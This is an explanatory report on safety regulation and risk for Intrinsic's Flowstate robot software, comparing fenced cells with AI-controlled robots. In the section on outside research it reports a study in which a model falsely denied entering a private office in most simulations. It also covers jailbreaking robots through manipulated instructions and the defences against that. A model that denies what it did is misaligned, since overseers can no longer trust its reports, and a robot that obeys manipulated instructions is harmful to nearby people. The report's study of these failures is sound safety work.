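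The AI Act would have added a second set of rules for cells with learned safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely removed this overlap when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It takes machinery out of most of the AI Act and instructs the European Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The change "long remained contentious", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation.

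The legal requirements for a learned component depend largely on whether it counts as a safety component. A person-detecting camera that stops the robot clearly does, since its purpose is to prevent injury. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or quality control, but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. In a fenced cell with a rated stop, a pose estimator's error might only ruin a connector, so the exclusion seems to apply. The same estimator could count as a safety component if people work beside an unfenced arm and their safety depends on the estimator locating objects correctly. The legal status of Intrinsic's perception software may therefore differ between cells that run identical software.

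The Machinery Regulation has a separate category for safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, and manufacturers must have an outside body assess these components. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats this category as central to the new rules. The term "self-evolving" fits software that keeps learning on the factory floor better than it fits a network whose training ends before delivery.

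Between January 2027 and August 2028, machine builders may have no AI-specific requirements to follow. The general safety requirements still apply in full, as EUROGIP notes, but standards bodies have not finished the detailed standards that would help manufacturers show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

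In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) publishes ISO 10218 as the national standard R15.06-2025. ISO standards do not address users' duties, so A3 added a third part for companies that use robot cells, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. This part matters to Intrinsic's customers because they run the cell for years after the integrator has left.

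R15.06 is also voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, has no standard specifically for industrial robots. It relies on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and on its rules for guarding machines and cutting off their power during servicing. Inspectors can cite a standard such as R15.06 as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard and how to reduce it. Under the power rule, a worker who reaches in to free a jammed connector must normally lock out the robot's power first, unless the job is minor, routine and part of production and other measures protect the worker just as effectively.

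Intrinsic names no safety standard in its Technical Specifications, Platform Terms or Robot Operating Terms, and does not claim in them to conform with ISO 10218, the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act. This does not mean that its Flowstate software falls short of them. ISO 10218 applies to robots and finished applications, and Flowstate is neither. If Intrinsic sold complete workcells like the modular prototype it showed in Chicago, it would be doing the integrator's work, and in the EU it could become the manufacturer.

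### Is this a sensible division of responsibility?

Leaving safety to the customer and integrator makes sense in two respects. Intrinsic cannot know whether a particular cell stands beside a walkway, how heavy the parts are or who clears the jams. A separate safety system can also protect people when the AI is wrong, because it does not depend on Flowstate's interpretation of the scene. Universal Robots' *PROFIsafe*, for example, describes a safety controller outside the robot that can command it to stop or slow down over a link that meets performance level d. After a command to slow down, the robot must be within its reduced limits in less than half a second. If it keeps violating them, its safety system cuts power to the motors.

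However, a protective stop only helps with hazards that trigger it. Suppose the software misjudges a grasp and the gripper loses a part while moving horizontally at 2 metres per second, 1.5 metres above the floor. The part will land about 1.1 metres away. Nobody has crossed the light curtain, so the protective stop is not triggered, and stopping the robot would not stop the part anyway. A solid guard could, but only if the integrator planned for thrown parts. Cutting power can even cause a drop if the gripper needs power to hold on. Safety-rated stops also do little to prevent damage to goods, such as bent connector pins, which the customer then has to pay for.

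The customer is also badly placed to judge some of the risks. Intrinsic knows far more than a machine shop does about when its Vision Model fails, but the Platform Terms make the customer responsible for verifying the accuracy of the services. For other high-risk products, Article 25 of the AI Act requires the supplier of an AI component and the company that builds it into the product to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The Commission does not have to carry this requirement over to machinery, so integrators may have to negotiate for details of known failures, and small integrators have little bargaining power.

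### Rapid changes and risk assessment

Intrinsic's main selling point is how quickly a cell can switch to a new part. But under ISO's definition, a new part or a new behaviour tree changes the robot application, and the original risk assessment may no longer apply.

A heavier part can make a robot arm take longer to stop, which can leave a light curtain too close to the hazard even if the AI handles the part perfectly. The standard method for placing a light curtain multiplies an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second by the time the system takes to detect a person and stop the arm. If that takes 0.4 seconds, the curtain must be at least 640 mm from the hazard, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach before the curtain detects them. If a heavier part raises the time to 0.6 seconds, the minimum becomes 960 mm before the allowance, and a curtain placed at the old minimum is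 320 mm too close.

Customers must install Intrinsic's critical updates within 15 days, or Intrinsic may suspend their access or install the updates for them. This is reasonable when an update fixes an injury risk. But an update that changes how a robot arm moves may require new tests, and a factory with dozens of robot cells may not be able to finish them in 15 days.

Assessing a range of tasks in advance is probably the best way to reconcile speed with safety. The integrator would set the maximum weight, speed and reach, list the permitted grippers and kinds of part, and assess the most hazardous combination. Software could then change the task freely within that range.

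| Change | Possible effect on people | Could an advance assessment cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Part lies elsewhere in the tray | The arm takes a different path | Yes, if it assumed that the arm could go anywhere within its rated limits |
| New part of similar weight | Sharper edges, or a less secure grip | Yes, within stated limits on shape and material |
| Heavier part | Longer stopping distance and a heavier object to drop | Only up to the assessed maximum |
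| Different gripper | New pinch points, or a drop when power fails | Only if the assessor included that gripper |
| New process, such as soldering | Heat and fumes | Usually not |
| Removal of a fence | People can touch the moving arm | No, unless the assessor had planned for an open cell |

Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but changes that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned do not count as substantial modifications. A well-documented range of tasks could therefore save the factory legal work as well as time.

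The drawback is that the integrator in the example above would have to place the curtain for the heaviest part from the start, giving up 320 mm of floor space even when the robot handles only light parts. This would also sacrifice some of the speed that Intrinsic promises, because the limits have to suit the worst case.

The limits that protect people also need to be set in the robot's safety system. Flowstate could usefully warn an engineer that a new part is heavier than the assessor allowed, but it is not a rated safety function, and the warning would work only if someone had entered the right weight.

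## What do outside researchers fear, and do Intrinsic's methods answer them?

Most outside criticism concerns AI-controlled robots in general. The experiments behind it put language models in charge of humanoids, household robots or imagined scenes. They did not test Flowstate, so applying their findings to Intrinsic requires reasoning from the design of its robot cells. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from inside Google.

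A typical Flowstate cell is a fenced arm with learned vision and planned motion. It differs from a humanoid run by a vision-language-action model because it has a fence and because its movements are planned instead of generated by the model. These differences are independent, since a factory could put a robot run by such a model behind a fence or use a planned arm without one. The fence and its safety-rated stop do most to protect people, while planning mainly makes errors easier to catch before the arm moves.

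### Rare errors in unfamiliar conditions

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) call reliability a core need, because people can only use a robot whose behaviour they can predict. They warn that even a 1% error rate could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

An Anthropic study shows that a model can appear to know how to behave and still fail in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in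 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often a real robot would fail. The gap between the written and simulated versions is more informative, since a model that answers in writing that toddlers shouldn't have knives can still hand a toddler a knife if it misreads the scene. The false denials matter in factories too, because an operator who trusts one won't check the robot's work.

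Some evidence also comes from real production lines. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, on 10 November 2026. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of loose bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them. One Gemini model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the pace, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). On more than 200 other tasks, Google DeepMind reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline. Relative gains like these don't show how many failures remain, since doubling a 40% success rate still leaves one attempt in five failing.

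A 96% success rate is close to the 93% that *GaP* measured for USB-C insertion with a program built from separate modules. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but neither result suggests that a modular program rarely fails. However, many of its failures do less harm. If a Flowstate pose estimator returns the wrong pose for a part, the planner still produces a path within the arm's joint limits and clear of the modelled fixtures, and the fence keeps people away. The usual result is a missed pick or a damaged connector. A similar mistake by a mobile robot in a corridor is more dangerous because someone may be standing beside it.

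Fewer surprises also arise in a fenced cell, because engineers choose the lamp, the tray and the parts. But the quick changeovers that Intrinsic promises weaken this advantage, because a cell that switches to a new part every week will regularly run in conditions that nobody has tested.

One way to prepare for this is to test the software in conditions it has not practised in. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test in which each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. The model is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. A factory could similarly tune a Flowstate application on one batch of parts, then test it on another batch under different lighting.

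### Misjudged danger and manipulated instructions

A robot can also see a scene correctly but fail to recognise that it is dangerous. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark built to measure this. All eight authors work at Google DeepMind Robotics, and one is also at Princeton University.

Jindal and colleagues started from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. They used AI models to turn the reports into short written scenarios and videos of 5 to 10 seconds. Five people answered safety questions about each one to establish the correct answers, and cases on which they disagreed too much were discarded. A third part of the benchmark pairs an artificial image with a limit on what the robot can do. For example, if the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, the model has to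 point to the objects the robot can handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation.

| Material | What the model had to do | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| The same scenarios | Judge whether the risk was highly severe | 88.7% on average for the same three models |
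| The same scenarios | Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% for the best model |
| 287 videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
| 164 images | Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at describing danger than at acting within physical limits. Their most common violations involved the shape and type of the gripper, such as choosing a hold that would let an unbalanced object twist free. The timing error is also large by factory standards. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed assumed when placing light curtains, covers 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds.

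These models are now more than a year old, and Jindal and colleagues found ways to improve them. More reasoning time reduced violations, especially for small models. Training a Gemini robotics model on just 200 extra examples brought its violation rate below that of every major model tested. But robots often have to react quickly, and the smaller, faster models that can do so generally scored worse.

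Newer models still have trouble with this kind of judgement. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models by giving each one four unsafe instructions 20 times. Four of the models, including OpenAI's Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll. No model refused any of the other three tasks more than once in 20 trials, though those tasks could have hurt someone nearby, for example by starting a fire. The models seem to recognise danger more readily when it looks like violence.

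Models can also miss harm that depends on a person's circumstances. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, reported that models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compared the act to breaking their leg. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no questions can't adequately test whether a model understands hazards. Their benchmark therefore includes 540 tasks that unfold over time and 1,092 that show a single moment.

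A fenced arm mostly avoids the problem because its safety doesn't depend on a model identifying what is dangerous. The light curtain stops the arm when anyone breaks the beam, whatever the pose estimator outputs. An engineer chooses a gripper suited to the part and can mark where to hold it, so people supply in advance much of the judgement that the models lacked.

However, a Flowstate planner can't detect a hazard that the risk assessor overlooked. If someone leaves a solvent-soaked rag beside a soldering iron, the planner will at most treat the rag as an obstacle. A scene-understanding model might identify the fire risk and warn a worker. Current models could be useful for this, as long as nobody removes a guard because of the extra warnings.

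People can also bypass a manufacturer's safeguards and make AI-controlled robots do dangerous things by manipulating their instructions, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford warn in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*. The first author, Alexander Robey, says keeping such robots safe will take far more than current efforts to align AI models.

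Software that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out is one promising answer to these fears. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested a method called RuleGraph on a 70-case benchmark. RuleGraph blocked every attack and still completed all the legitimate work, while three other methods let through 3% to 10% of attacks. By the 3/n rule, a method with no failures in 70 cases could still have a failure rate of about 4%.

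The models are improving too. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of manipulated requests in a new benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). An earlier robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, had resisted 82%. Argon's score does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5.

A Flowstate cell running a fixed behaviour tree takes no spoken or written requests during production, so this risk is small for now. An intruder could still alter the program through the network, which is an ordinary cybersecurity problem. The risk would grow if Intrinsic let workers direct a cell by talking to a Gemini model.

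### Movement that is hard to predict or certify

Critics also doubt that existing safety rules are adequate for a model that controls movement directly. Hsu (2026) writes in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that robot safety frameworks assume deterministic machines in controlled surroundings. The position paper *Embodied AI* (2025) finds that policies written for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't cover all the risks of AI-controlled machines, and recommends mandatory testing and certification.

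General-purpose models make testing harder because nobody can list everything they might do. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* explains that for decades, researchers trained a separate controller for each job, such as climbing stairs or stitching wounds. An engineer can list most of the ways a robot could fall on stairs, but not most of the ways it could go wrong when it accepts any request.

Planned motion helps here because an engineer can inspect the pose separately, whereas software that checks a vision-language-action model's next movement can't readily detect whether the model was reaching for the right object. This advantage is limited, though, because planned motion is only as predictable as the learned pose behind it. Both designs rely on a rated stop that works independently of the AI to protect people.

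This is close to what an Oxford researcher recommends in Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*. The researcher wants safety to be separate from the AI model's decisions, with added layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as protected zones around people. A fence is a crude but effective layer of this kind. That protection comes from established industrial practice rather than from Intrinsic, which leaves the fence and the rated stop to its customers.

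Benchmarks can't replace such a layer. Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps they found will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849, but this seems optimistic. A system with a perfect score on their 164 images could still have a violation rate of up to 1.8%. Converting an accuracy score into the hourly failure rate that ISO 13849 uses also requires knowing how often the robot meets a hazard.

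*ARC* (2026) makes a related criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer benchmark that Google DeepMind introduced with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The benchmark tests how a model behaves, but it doesn't certify a complete system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* proposes two further layers of governance for these gaps. The integrator's risk assessment already covers much of this in a fenced cell.

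### Google DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind combines several imperfect safeguards, which its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices should cover. The document divides them into semantic safety (roughly, whether the model understands that an action is dangerous), physical safety (whether the movement stays within safe limits) and operational safety (how people deploy and supervise the robot).

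The method works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss one hazard in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss about one hazard in 1,000. If one misread camera image defeats all of them, all three will miss the same one in ten. A Gemini model that uses the same camera to judge the scene and to detect people could have this weakness. A light curtain, by contrast, uses a separate sensor and no neural network.

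Google DeepMind designs its models to stop work when they detect a person entering the robot's area, but with Gemini Robotics 1.5 the company described this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) later described a model that halts a humanoid when someone comes near. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the latest model as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Better detection of people would be welcome, but it would not by itself give the system a rated performance level.

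Google DeepMind also tells users that they are responsible for using its models safely and that it has not tested them on every make of robot. A customer who ran Gemini in a Flowstate cell would therefore have to verify both the model and Intrinsic's software, although both come from Google.

### What Gemini could change in a Flowstate cell

The effect of adopting Gemini depends on the job Intrinsic gives it. Google's ER 2 model accepts text, images, video and audio but produces only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), so it needs other software to move an arm. Flowstate's skills could do that. Another Google model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, can control the arm itself.

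| Gemini's job | What people or software can check before the arm moves | Risk most likely to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a behaviour tree during set-up | The whole tree, including in simulation | A reviewer approves a plausible mistake |
| Choosing skills while the cell runs | Each planned path, but not the full sequence in advance | Manipulated instructions, or a skill used at the wrong moment |
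| Controlling the joints directly | The next few movements, if a separate scene model is available | Rare errors and unpredictable movement |

If Gemini chose skills during production, the planner would still check other paths for collisions, but Intrinsic's contact skill moves without that check. Gemini could therefore drive the arm into something by calling the skill in the wrong place. Engineers could reduce this risk by using conventional software to restrict contact moves to a small region around the socket.

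Letting Gemini choose skills would also complicate the risk assessment, because a model that composes a new sequence for each job could change the robot application many times a day. An integrator assessing the risks in advance would have to cover every sequence the model could compose.

Direct control may arrive sooner than Intrinsic's current products suggest. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that Astra, a general-purpose model, has already beaten leading vision-language-action models at manipulating objects. If robots stay behind a fence, switching to direct control would mostly threaten reliability, though it would also add to the risk from hazards that a stop can't prevent, such as thrown parts. The danger to people would increase much more if a factory took down the fence because Gemini can notice people.
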